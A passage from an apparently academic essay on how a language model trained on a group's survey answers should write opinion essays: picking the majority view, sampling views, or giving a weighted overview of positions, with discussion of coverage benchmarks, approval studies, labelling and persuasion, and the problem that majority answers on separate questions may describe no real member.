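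Sorensen and colleagues warn that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. Fixing the random seed lets an auditor reproduce an essay, but the side it takes still depends on an arbitrary number. A school that needs one essay for its website also has little use for correct proportions across a thousand essays it will never request. Small batches are a problem too, since about one in six batches of ten will contain more essays against uniforms than in favour. A system that knows it must write ten can avoid this by writing six in favour and four against, in random order. No such fix exists for a single essay, and defenders of random drawing would do better to concede that case.

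Matching a group's shares also means reproducing its ugly opinions. If 8% of parents want schools to cane pupils who break the uniform rules, eight essays in a hundred will argue for caning. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the draw to a window of reasonable views, and elsewhere mention a minimum level of support as one way to define it. A minimum of 10% would remove the caning essays. In the five-policy example, though, a minimum of 15% would remove plain colours, which only 10% of members put first but 85% could accept. First-choice support is a poor measure of harm, so the filter would have to use what members find tolerable, or apply a separate safety rule.

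Halpern and colleagues call a viewpoint an outlier if it disagrees with people more than five times as often as the most agreeable viewpoint possible. They prove that in a set of viewpoints that matches people's preferences perfectly, outliers can carry at most a quarter of the total weight, and removing them leaves a mean squared error of at most 1/16. On a single two-sided question, this cut-off would drop any view held by less than a sixth of the group. It would keep the view of those who oppose uniforms, since they disagree with 60% of members and supporters disagree with 40%, which is only one and a half times as often. It would also keep a hateful view with 40% support, so pruning outliers cannot replace a judgment about content.

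Finally, a random draw requires knowing what share of the group holds each view, and for most open questions nobody knows. Sorensen and colleagues add that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match. A request that names the group identifies the population but doesn't supply the shares. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to estimate the shares without survey answers. They combine public statistics on age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity into groups, have a model generate several perspectives for each group, and average the answers those perspectives lead to. On about 2,000 questions from 131 countries, this beat the best earlier method that used no survey answers. On held-out questions, it also beat Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning with three of the four models tested.

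The remaining error is large. The best version had an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.27 to 0.29 from the real shares, depending on the model. On a two-option question, that is a larger error than mistaking a 60% share for 30%. A system that used such an estimate to draw a member at random could write mostly essays against uniforms for a group that favours them.

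## The case for setting out the range of positions

An overview essay is less exposed to that kind of error because it still gives both sides' reasons, even if the system's estimate of how many people hold each view is badly wrong. At worst, it also states a wrong percentage, which anyone with the survey can correct.

Defenders of the overview also make the more basic argument that a group split 60 to 40 on uniforms has no single opinion, as a person can. Its members disagree, and that disagreement is the most important thing to know about the group's views. No single modal or sampled essay shows it, so defenders argue that a reader who sees only one text needs one that describes the disagreement if it is to be faithful to the group. A parents' association may send a newspaper only its official case for uniforms, but a reporter writing about what the parents think would quote both camps.

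### A list of views, with or without numbers

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds accept it. Whether a school requires uniforms has a correct answer, but there are several reasonable answers to whether it should, which together form the Overton window. To find the reasonable answers, they suggest surveying a population, grouping similar replies, and then polling people again about which are reasonable. They want a model's response to combine all the answers judged reasonable, partly because models often give confident but inconsistent advice, which affects people's decisions.

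Once a view is inside the window, the number of people who hold it doesn't matter under this definition, so an overview can be weighted or unweighted. An unweighted overview explains why some members want uniforms and others oppose them. A weighted overview adds that 60% of the group support uniforms and 40% oppose them. If those shares were reversed, only the weighted overview would have to change.

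### How assistants came to answer "both"

Many post-trained models already tend to write overviews before anyone fine-tunes them on a survey. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) gave an early demonstration in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions, including whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, to Llama 2 7B before and after its training as an assistant, and collected five responses to each question from each version. GPT-4 labelled each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model mostly gave both, and the chat model's five responses to the same question agreed with one another much more often. Its responses averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

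Lake and colleagues concluded that assistant training had moved the variety once spread across many responses into each single response. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, what the chat model left out was mostly unhelpful. Because of this shift, a post-trained model that writes overviews after being fine-tuned on a group's answers may have written them before the fine-tuning too.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later studies have had more mixed results. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, models discussed values on both sides of a case, with an average coverage score of 0.86, and then recommended one option. Their score for balance of emphasis was lower, at 0.61, which suggests they may spend more words on the side they choose. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover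 fewer views after a user reveals a belief. A parent who mentions that she hates uniforms may get a narrower overview than one who doesn't.

The labels may be unreliable. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models recognise opinions in mixed discussions, and found that they overcount viewpoints and misread arguments that concede a point before rejecting it. A judge model with this weakness could apply the label "both" to an essay that concedes uniforms cost money but still argues for them.

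### How much of the range models cover

Two sides are also too few for most questions. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, criticise yes/no questions as unrealistic and measure coverage against the views that people actually express. If $W(x)$ is the set of distinct views on question $x$, the coverage of a model's response $M(x)$ is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|W(x)|} \sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

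The term in the sum is 1 if the response covers view $y$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the fraction of views covered.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the US to find the range of views on 60 questions. Each participant answered three of the questions in their own words and voted on at least ten of other participants' answers. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of eight models' responses represented their perspective. A response counted as covering a view if the people who held that view gave it an average rating of at least 4. This is a harder test than having a judge model look for a mention of the view, because the people who hold the view decide whether the response represents it.

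A second version of the score weights each view by the share of participants who hold it. The algorithm found six views on gun control. About 61% of participants called for stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position. A response that covered only those two views would score 2/6, or 0.33, on the first version and about 0.66 on the second.

| | Every view counts equally | Views weighted by share |
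|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models' responses pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical response that covers one view | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest view) |

The bottom row gives some support for the modal essay, since a response that satisfied only the largest group would beat seven of the eight models on the weighted score. But people who share a view often disagree about whether a given text represents it, so one essay may not satisfy that whole group.

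For the uniforms group, an overview that both sides accept scores 1 on either version. A modal essay scores 0.5 unweighted and 0.6 weighted, and a sampled essay averages 0.5 and 0.52. Real questions produce many more views, between seven and ten on average, and very few people hold some of them. The question on gay conversion therapy produced 13 views. Three models covered only two of them and still scored 0.82 on the weighted version. An essay can therefore get a very low unweighted score for leaving out opinions that hardly anyone holds.

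More recent models were not clearly better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict participants' ratings on the 15 most political questions. On those questions, the original eight models scored between 0.22 and 0.36, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, Grok-4 0.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19.

Models may do better when someone trains them for coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, had models list perspectives and then summarise them, and rewarded each response by the formula

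$$R = \alpha_{\text{cov}} \frac{\text{reference views matched}}{\text{all reference views}} + \alpha_{\text{uniq}} \frac{\text{distinct views listed}}{\text{all views listed}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Training awarded up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for distinctness and 0.2 for correct formatting. This raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for expressing the reference views from 21.0 to 47.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4, a much larger model explicitly told to give several perspectives, scored 39.2. On an adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which used a judge model in place of human raters, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.44 to the trained Qwen3-8B's 0.43. So even a model explicitly asked for the range of views leaves a lot out, at least by this judge's ratings.

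When Fu and colleagues removed the distinctness term, the responses kept getting longer, because the model could raise its coverage by adding text. On *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, responses with more sentences also tend to score higher on coverage. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the fraction of the views in a response that people really hold. In the five-policy example, an essay that described all five policies and five invented ones would score 1 on coverage and 0.5 on validity.

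In Fu and colleagues' work, a language model wrote the reference views and people then checked them, so high coverage partly reflects agreement with another model about what people think. The reward also counts every view equally, so it trains a model to write the unweighted overview. Someone who wanted a weighted one would have to supply the share of people who hold each view separately.

### What readers on each side approve of

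The best argument for the modal essay was that more members agree with it than with a randomly drawn one. That comparison left out the overview, which takes no stance for members to agree or disagree with. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they approved of a response, whether or not it took their side. The same measure could be used to compare the overview with the other two essays.

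The study covered 20 divisive US issues, with ten questions on each adapted from Reddit posts. Five models answered every question as they would by default. GPT-5.4 also wrote a response for each side and a balanced response, which gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each of 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one response on each, without knowing which model had written it or how. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

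| Response by GPT-5.4 | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Stray and colleagues call a response neutral if no other response would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and if, among the responses that meet this condition, it has the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The balanced response was neutral by this definition on 60% of issues, and no other type was on more than 15%.

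These averages allow a rough calculation for the uniforms group. Readers gave a one-sided response about 0.75 if it was on their side and about 0.48 if it was not, so a modal essay would average about 0.64 across a group split 60/40. A sampled essay would average about 0.62 and an overview about 0.69. The modal essay would match the overview only if the majority reached roughly 78%, so on this measure the overview scores higher than both alternatives in any fairly evenly divided group. However, the participants were judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who has asked for an opinion essay may be less pleased to receive a balanced one.

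The overview's advantage also varies by issue. Compared with a response that argued their own side, approval of the balanced response was 26% lower among conservatives on abortion and 14% lower among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Each side got one paragraph, so Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant who read a balanced response about school vouchers objected that the issue did not have two sides. Adding one group's view can lower another group's approval, but it never lowers the coverage score.

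Poole-Dayan and colleagues found weak evidence of the same tension. Among the seven models they tested, those with higher coverage tended to be the ones that people in a separate study had judged more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. Stray and colleagues also found that average fairness ratings were no more than 2% lower for balanced responses than for one-sided ones. Many readers who would have preferred their own side's case therefore still thought the balanced one fair.

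### Why developers make it the default

A company whose chatbot serves people of every political view has a reason to prefer an essay that both sides can tolerate. Government contractors have a further reason, because in July 2025 the White House required them to supply "ideologically neutral" AI.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, uses politics to explain why it sets defaults. Without them, a model would have to work out in each conversation how to reconcile a neutral stance with helping a user debate, which would make it less predictable. OpenAI summarises the principle as avoiding "steering users with an agenda" and defaulting to objectivity. The technology site Maginative, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, gives the example of a question about taxation, which a model should answer with pros and cons and no built-in stance.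 In *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes OpenAI lists for its latest update concern other matters, such as how models relate to teenagers.

Anthropic takes a similar approach. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had rewritten Claude's standing instructions to tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, use neutral terms, and be able to state opposing views well enough to pass for someone who holds them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a test that compares a model's answers to paired prompts from opposite sides. When Claude did the grading, it marked a pair down if one answer had noticeably deeper arguments or better evidence. A model could pass this test by writing equally strong one-sided essays for either side, so even-handedness in Anthropic's sense doesn't always require an overview of the positions.

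These rules apply when nobody has told a company's assistant to take a side, and users can override many of them. They are a good reason for a general chatbot to write overviews by default, but much weaker evidence about how to represent a particular group. The companies were trying to avoid influencing readers, and a modal essay labelled as one group's majority view might not influence them much either.

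### Objections

Someone who asks for an opinion essay and gets an overview of opinions can fairly say that the model has dodged the request. Defenders reply that the group has no single opinion to give. An overview does suit a reader who wants to know what the group thinks, but it doesn't help a pupil who needs a speech for one side of a debate. It also fails for synthetic respondents, because a researcher who asks a hundred simulated parents for their views would get a hundred descriptions of the same group instead of individual answers. A model could set out both sides and then commit to one, as the models in the clinical study did, but it would still need a rule for choosing the side, so it would still face the choice between the modal and the sampled essay.

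The charge of false balance is more serious. Giving two views equal space suggests that they have equal support. For the uniforms group the distortion is small, since a reader who guesses 50/50 is off by a total variation distance of 0.1. If one camp is the 8% of parents who want caning, the same guess is off by 0.42. Stating each view's support, as Sorensen and colleagues propose, addresses this problem, although they warned in 2024 that language models struggled to do it.

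Reporting how many people support each position does not correct false balance when the facts favour one side. A response that gives both sides on whether dinosaurs were aboard Noah's Ark would still mislead if it added accurate polling figures, because the number of people who believe something is not evidence that it happened. Sorensen and colleagues' distinction between correct and reasonable answers is meant to keep such questions out of the overview. But many value disputes contain factual claims, such as whether uniforms reduce bullying. A careful overview would report the evidence for those claims and use percentages only for the question of what schools should do. In Stray and colleagues' study, participants complained about false balance more often for balanced responses than for default ones, but they strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced responses, compared with 14% of the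 one-sided ones.

Finally, an overview that doesn't give the share of the group holding each position leaves out what the model learned from fine-tuning. An essay that says "some parents favour uniforms and others don't" would fit almost any group of parents, and a model with no survey training could have written it. Such an overview fails as a use of the training, though it may still be a good essay for other purposes.

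The weighted overview survives it, and unlike the alternatives, it lets a reader learn the 60/40 split from a single text. Estimating the split from sampled essays to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take more than ninety of them. Whether models can state a group's shares accurately in prose needs testing, but a developer can avoid relying on that skill by reading the probabilities of A and B from the fine-tuned model and putting them in the essay instructions. The figures would then be as accurate as the model's fit on that question. The reasons given in the essay would not have the same backing, because the survey letters don't record them.

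## The case for letting the request decide, and telling the reader what the essay is

The modal, sampled and overview essays are each unsuitable for some of the people who might ask for an essay. On a fourth view, this shows that no one kind of essay is right in general, because people ask for different things, and the model should write whichever kind the request calls for. Leibo and colleagues hold a broader version of this view, that appropriate behaviour for any AI system depends on its role and setting.

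### Four requests about one group

"Write as a member of this group" calls for a sampled essay. "A member" could be anyone in the group, so the model should pick one member's view at random and argue for it. Either a supporter's or an opponent's essay is a good answer to a single request. Modal essays look wrong only over many requests, because ten of them would all favour uniforms, while ten members picked at random would all do so only about 0.6% of the time. An overview doesn't fit, because a member would give her own opinion.

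Small changes in wording matter. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) used prompts that ask a model to respond as a typical member of a group. The typical member of the uniforms group supports uniforms, so a model that took "typical" literally would favour them every time. But the benchmark compares the model's answers with the group's full distribution of answers, which they would not match.

A request to "write the group's statement" calls for a modal essay, at least if the group decides by majority, as the parents' association did. A group that decides by consensus needs something like the case for plain colours. Survey letters don't record how a group makes decisions, so the model should write "most of our members" unless it has evidence that the group voted.

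When the request is "What does this group think?", the model should write a weighted overview. The question is factual, and the correct answer includes both the 60% and the 40%, which neither a modal nor a sampled essay would report.

People disagree about how the model should answer "What do you think?" because the question is about the model, and how many of the group hold each view may be irrelevant. Suh and colleagues name a group in every prompt, so their training gives a model no reason to adopt that group's views when a prompt leaves the name out. Some people think a language model has no opinions to report and should set out the positions, as developers' rules on contested topics often require. Others want it to say which side it leans toward, since hiding a lean doesn't remove it. The answer may also depend on whether the trainers meant to change the model's own preferences or only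 to teach it about the group.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models whether they supported or opposed 92 American policies. Several models that took sides when told to pretend to be voters refused when told to answer as language models. The models that still answered most questions largely kept the same positions. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model has no single ideology, only a family of answer patterns that vary with its role and instructions. If so, asking a model "what do you think?" gives it one more role, and its answer is no more its real opinion than the answers it gives in other roles.

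Models already adjust to the request to some extent. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), the same models gave balanced answers to direct questions, argued opposing sides when told to debate, and took definite stances as judges. The paper compares these roles to Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The last comparison is loose, because a judge that defaults to "no" on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections isn't reproducing the distribution of any group's answers.

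### Describing a group and deciding what to write

For any pluralistic system, Wu and Bodhwani ask what the model should do with disagreement and whose preferences count. The three kinds of pluralism are the possible answers to the first question. The answer to the second can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup, and the choice can change the essay. Suppose half the uniforms group have children in primary school and half in secondary school, and that 80% of the primary parents favour uniforms but only 40% of the secondary parents do. The overall figure is still 60%. A model that swapped the two subgroups' views would match the whole group perfectly but be wrong by 40 percentage points about each half. If the request comes from a secondary school's newsletter, a randomly drawn secondary parent should oppose uniforms 60% of the time.

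Wu and Bodhwani also separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. An estimate of public opinion should preserve the real shares, but a tool for public deliberation may be designed to give neglected arguments more space, and a fairness policy may put the worst-served group first. They write that these systems "need not share a single optimum". This supports letting the request determine the kind of essay, because modal, sampled and overview essays can all be based on the same accurate estimate of 60%, and a better survey would not show which one to write.

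A sceptic could object that "it depends on the request" excuses any essay, since every essay suits some request. But once the request is fixed, the model can clearly fail. Wu and Bodhwani want evidence that naming a group brings a model closer to that group's real answers, and they suggest measuring this by

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_H^g$ is the group's answer distribution, $P_0$ is the model's distribution when the request doesn't name the group, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution when the request does, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. Suppose 60% of the uniforms group favours uniforms, and a model favours them in 90% of its essays when no group is named and in 30% when asked to write as a member of that group. Naming the group changed the essays a lot, but $\Delta_g$ is zero because both figures are 30 points from the correct 60%.

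A model can also be good at one kind of response and poor at another. *VITAL* separately scores how well a model covers the range of views, how faithfully it takes a requested perspective, and how closely its answers match the share of people who give each answer. One system, which combines small models trained on different communities' texts, trailed the best method on coverage by as much as 55.5% but came out ahead in some tests of answer shares.

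### Teaching a model the difference

One way to train for this is to tag every example. For the uniforms question, a trainer might write ten essays tagged "member", six in favour and four against, then ten tagged "statement", all in favour, and ten tagged "overview", each giving both sides' reasons and the share of the group on each side. The model learns to predict each essay from its question and tag. Later, the user's wording or the surrounding software supplies the tag.

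Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why tags help. A model trained on unmarked text from Wikipedia and Reddit has to guess from the preceding words which of the two it is continuing, and a few Reddit-like sentences can tip it into writing like Reddit. With $k$ for the kind of essay, the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{essay} \mid \text{request}) = \sum_k P(\text{essay} \mid \text{request}, k)\, P(k \mid \text{request})$$

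A tag fixes $k$, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Suppose that without a tag the model treats an unclear request as "member" 50% of the time, "statement" 30% of the time and "overview" 20% of the time. Then 60% of its texts favour uniforms, 20% oppose them and 20% are overviews. That mixture fits none of the three requests, even if the model writes each kind of essay perfectly.

Researchers have used tags like this for years. A 2019 model called CTRL learned to follow codes based on where a text came from, such as a web address or a Reddit forum. Castillo and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model from scratch with 844 possible signals about the upcoming text. The model receives these signals through a separate channel that the text cannot alter, and it kept following them under adversarial prompts where the comparison methods failed. For essays, a channel like this might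 stop a parent's earlier complaints about uniforms from narrowing the overview she asks for.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute. It leaves the model unchanged and trains new input tokens that each switch on one behaviour. Users can combine the tokens with each other and with written instructions. However, the tests used behaviours that a program can check, and whether an essay represents a group fairly is much harder to check.

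No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a group's answer shares and also given it a tag for each kind of essay. The closest is by Dierking and colleagues, who used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained three models to prefer one end. As training went on, the models increasingly chose the trained answer even when told to follow the opposite principle. They could still argue the other side in their own words for longer, but that ability eventually declined too. A model trained only on modal essays might therefore become worse at writing an opponent's essay on request.

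Dierking and colleagues also found a fairly easy repair. They trained versions of Llama-3.1 that had almost entirely lost the ability to follow both sides to identify which of two answers expressed a given view. Success at following either side on request rose from near zero to over 90% on new multiple-choice questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. The identification questions were worded much like the test instructions, so that similarity may explain some of the gain. The result is encouraging for tagged essays, but it doesn't show that a model would keep three kinds of essay apart or get the shares right.

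### What one reader can tell from one essay

The person who requests an essay knows what they asked for, but someone who later reads it on a school website may not. Even if she knows that the author's side was drawn at random, she learns little about the group's split from one draw. If she began with no idea of the split, her best estimate of support would be 67% after an essay in favour and 33% after an essay against.

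Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both speakers know doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, so the model isn't lying, though it might add a caveat. But a published essay also reaches readers who may not know it was written on request. The parent who requested an essay against uniforms knows it is performative, but her neighbour may take it for a sincere opinion, or for what parents generally think. The constitution's honesty rules mainly concern giving the user false impressions, so they don't settle what the model owes the neighbour.

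A label can give her the information the parent already has. Without one, "schools should not require uniforms" is a claim about schools. Under the heading "one view from this group, held by about 40%", it becomes an example of what some members think, and the publisher is claiming that about 40% of the group hold it, which anyone with the survey can check. A modal essay would need a different label, such as "the most common view in this group, held by about 60%". Both percentages apply only to the stance, not to the reasons the essay gives.

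Labels matter because one-sided text changes readers' minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read one message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone read a persuasive message, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers change without one. The study also used little-debated policies on which people had weak opinions, so an essay on a familiar subject like uniforms could well have a smaller effect.

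*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger British experiment in which 7,996 readers saw single opinion paragraphs written with or without AI assistance. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than those people had written alone, and 2.87 points further where the AI had most changed how the author came across. In the paper's main study, AI assistance also made authors seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. An essay accurately labelled "held by about 40%" could therefore still make that 40% sound more extreme than they are.

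Much of the persuasive effect seems to come from the one-sidedness itself. In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, Aldahoul and colleagues tested three-minute conversations with chatbots. A model told to argue one side moved people's stances toward that side by 10.6 percentage points more than the same model talking naturally, which had no detectable effect.

Telling readers what an AI was instructed to do can reduce its persuasive effect much more than telling them only that the text is AI-generated. Gallegos and colleagues told some readers that an AI had written a message and others that a human expert had, and neither label significantly changed the message's effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar result for conversations. Among 1,500 British adults, a persuasive chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without a label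 and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue and the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

A label giving the share of the group that holds a view resembles the disclosure that worked, because it tells readers something they couldn't have guessed. But none of these studies tested such a label on an essay, and learning that 40% of parents agree with a text is less alarming than learning that a chatbot had instructions to conceal its aim. A label reading "held by about 60%" might even make the essay more persuasive, if readers like to side with the majority.

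### A default for unmarked requests

Many users don't say which essay they want. "Write an essay about this group and school uniforms" could mean any of the three, and the model still has to write something. Critics can fairly say that letting the request decide settles only the easy cases and leaves the original question open for the rest.

The reply is that a default does less harm if users can easily override it. Dierking and colleagues call a default an "overridable starting point" and give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it learns the user is vegan. Developers can also choose the default through training. The model that Fu and colleagues trained writes overviews without being told to. Dierking and colleagues propose a method closer to the sampled essay. The developer sets how often each side should appear across all requests on a topic, a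 judge model rates the stances of sampled responses, and training penalises the model when the overall mix strays from the target. In a preliminary test, this moved the mix closer to the target.

To choose between such defaults, a developer can imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, as Anthropic suggests, because the model's reply works more like a policy than a single choice. Some want a speech for a debate, and others want to know what the group thinks. A pupil who wanted a speech will notice at once if she gets an overview and ask again, but a reader who wanted to know what the group thinks may never notice that an essay is one-sided, and it may shift her own opinion. The overview is therefore the safer default when a request names only a group. If the request says "opinion essay", it more naturally means a one-sided text, and the model can label it as such and offer to write the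 other side.

This reply assumes that someone reads the essay and can ask again. If a script requests a thousand essays with no one checking them along the way, it will get the default kind every time, so the researcher has to name the kind of essay in the request.

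## Whether separate answer shares can yield a coherent author

A label such as "held by about 60%" is enough for an essay that makes one claim, but most opinion essays make several. A parent who argues for school uniforms will probably also say who should pay for them and what should happen to pupils who don't wear them, and readers take all of it as one person's view. Most training on a group's opinions teaches the answer shares for each question separately, which statisticians call marginal distributions. An essay with several claims also depends on the joint distribution, the share of people who hold each combination of answers, which can't be worked out from the marginal distributions alone.

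### A majority view that nobody holds

Suppose 60% of the group want schools to require uniforms, 60% think any uniform should be the same for boys and girls, and 60% think schools should send home pupils who don't wear it. A modal essay built from these shares argues all three points. But 40% of members reject each claim, so every member could reject at least one of the three. The table shows one way this could happen.

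| Share of group | Require uniforms | Same for boys and girls | Send pupils home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | yes | yes | no |
| 25% | yes | no | yes |
| 20% | no | yes | yes |
| 5% | no | yes | no |
| 15% | no | no | yes |

Each column has 60% in favour, yet no row has three yeses. The modal essay then speaks for no one. If $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ are the shares that accept each of $k$ claims, the share that accepts all of them can lie anywhere in the range

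$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; \text{share accepting all} \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

If three claims each have 60% support, anywhere from 0 to 60% of members could accept all three, so we can infer very little from the separate shares about how many would agree with the whole essay. With two such claims, at least 20% must accept both, because the 40% who reject each claim can make up at most 80% of the group. Average support must exceed two thirds for three claims, or 80% for five, to guarantee that at least one member accepts them all.

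*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes a real case of this, a California ballot with several propositions where no voter was on the winning side of every one. It also shows that, with three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for.

One argument for the modal essay is that members agree, on average, with more of its claims than with those of any alternative. In the table, the average member accepts 1.8 of its three claims, compared with 1.6 for an essay arguing the most common combination, uniforms for everyone but no sending home. However, 35% of members would accept that second essay in full, and none would accept the first in full. Counting accepted claims makes sense for a parents' association that has voted on each point and wants to announce its decisions, but much less sense for an opinion essay,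 which readers will take to be what somebody thinks.

### Answers drawn one at a time

Drawing views at random can still produce an author unlike anyone in the group if the model draws each claim separately. Suppose a group splits 50/50 on each of five questions about school discipline, from uniforms to phones, and the same half takes the strict side every time, so the group holds only two combinations of views. A model that answers each question independently takes the strict side on all five with probability $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32, and the lenient side on all five equally often. Only 1 in 16 of its essays would therefore express a combination of views that anyone in the group holds. The total variation distance between the model and the group is 0 on each question but about 0.94 on whole combinations.

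Huang, Li and Shao (2026) point out in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* that a model can match the answer shares on just two questions even though none of its simulated respondents resembles a real one. If half the people answer yes to both questions and half answer no to both, the model can match the shares exactly by having half its simulated respondents answer yes only to the first question and the other half answer yes only to the second.

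The problem also arises when opinions are imperfectly correlated. If a model drew its answer to each of the three claims in the table separately, about 38% of its essays would argue a combination that no member holds, and more than half of those would say yes to all three claims. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) describes a simple program that drew each answer at random from the shares in the respondent's political party. Even with party taken into account, the program's answers on different topics were only about half as correlated as real people's.

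### Majorities that contradict each other

The views in the table are an unusual mixture, but one person could hold all three without contradiction. When one claim follows from others, the majority answers may be inconsistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court case from legal scholarship. Three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. Two of the three accept each point, but two also find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call this general problem the discursive dilemma.

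The uniforms group could have the same trouble:

- 40% want schools to require uniforms and parents to buy them.
- 40% think schools should buy whatever they require, but should not require uniforms.
- 20% want schools to require uniforms and buy them.

Of the group's members, 60% think schools should require uniforms, 60% think schools should buy whatever they require, and 80% reject the conclusion that schools should buy uniforms. An essay that followed the majority on each point would contradict itself, although each member's views are consistent.

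In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so a majority accepts each point, but all three reject the conclusion and vote against the sacrifice.

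List and Pettit prove that better voting rules cannot remove the problem entirely. No fixed procedure can accept every possible set of consistent individual judgments, count all members equally, settle every proposition by the same rule, and always return a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them. They therefore consider which requirements a group could relax. A group can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, but the uniforms group would then buy uniforms against the wishes of 80% of its members. It can also appoint one person to decide, which guarantees consistency but gives up equal treatment. Sampling an essay is similar, except that the person is drawn by lot, so all members have an equal chance of being the author.

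The majority answers are coherent if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything, so the modal essay expresses a real person's views. It may take a survey of individuals to find out whether the members line up this way.

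It also helps to know how the claims depend on each other. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting is certain to respect a logical rule only if the rule breaks down into conditions on at most two claims each. "Nobody should send pupils home for breaking a rule that schools shouldn't have" links two claims. If the majority answers broke it, one majority would support sending pupils home and another would oppose requiring uniforms. Two majorities always share at least one member, and that member would be breaking the rule as well. The rule about buying uniforms links three claims, so this argument fails. (Cyclic majorities, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, have the same three-part structure.)

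### Training on whole questionnaires

One remedy is to train on complete questionnaires, which link each person's answers. Huang and colleagues did this in September 2026 by fine-tuning two copies of a language model and combining the copies' outputs.

One copy of the model learns the answer shares through ordinary single-question training, where each input contains one question and a person's background, such as country, age and education. The other copy learns which answers go together. It predicts each answer with the same person's earlier answers in its input, and the questions come in a different random order each time. The second copy then fills in 16 complete questionnaires for each person to be simulated.

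The questionnaires may have plausible combinations of answers but the wrong overall shares. To correct this, a computer gives some questionnaires more weight and others less until the total for each answer matches the first model's prediction, and then draws whole questionnaires according to those weights. It never changes an answer inside a questionnaire. In the ideal version of the method, the new weights satisfy

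$$Q(y) \propto P(y)\, e^{\lambda_1(y_1) + \cdots + \lambda_m(y_m)}$$

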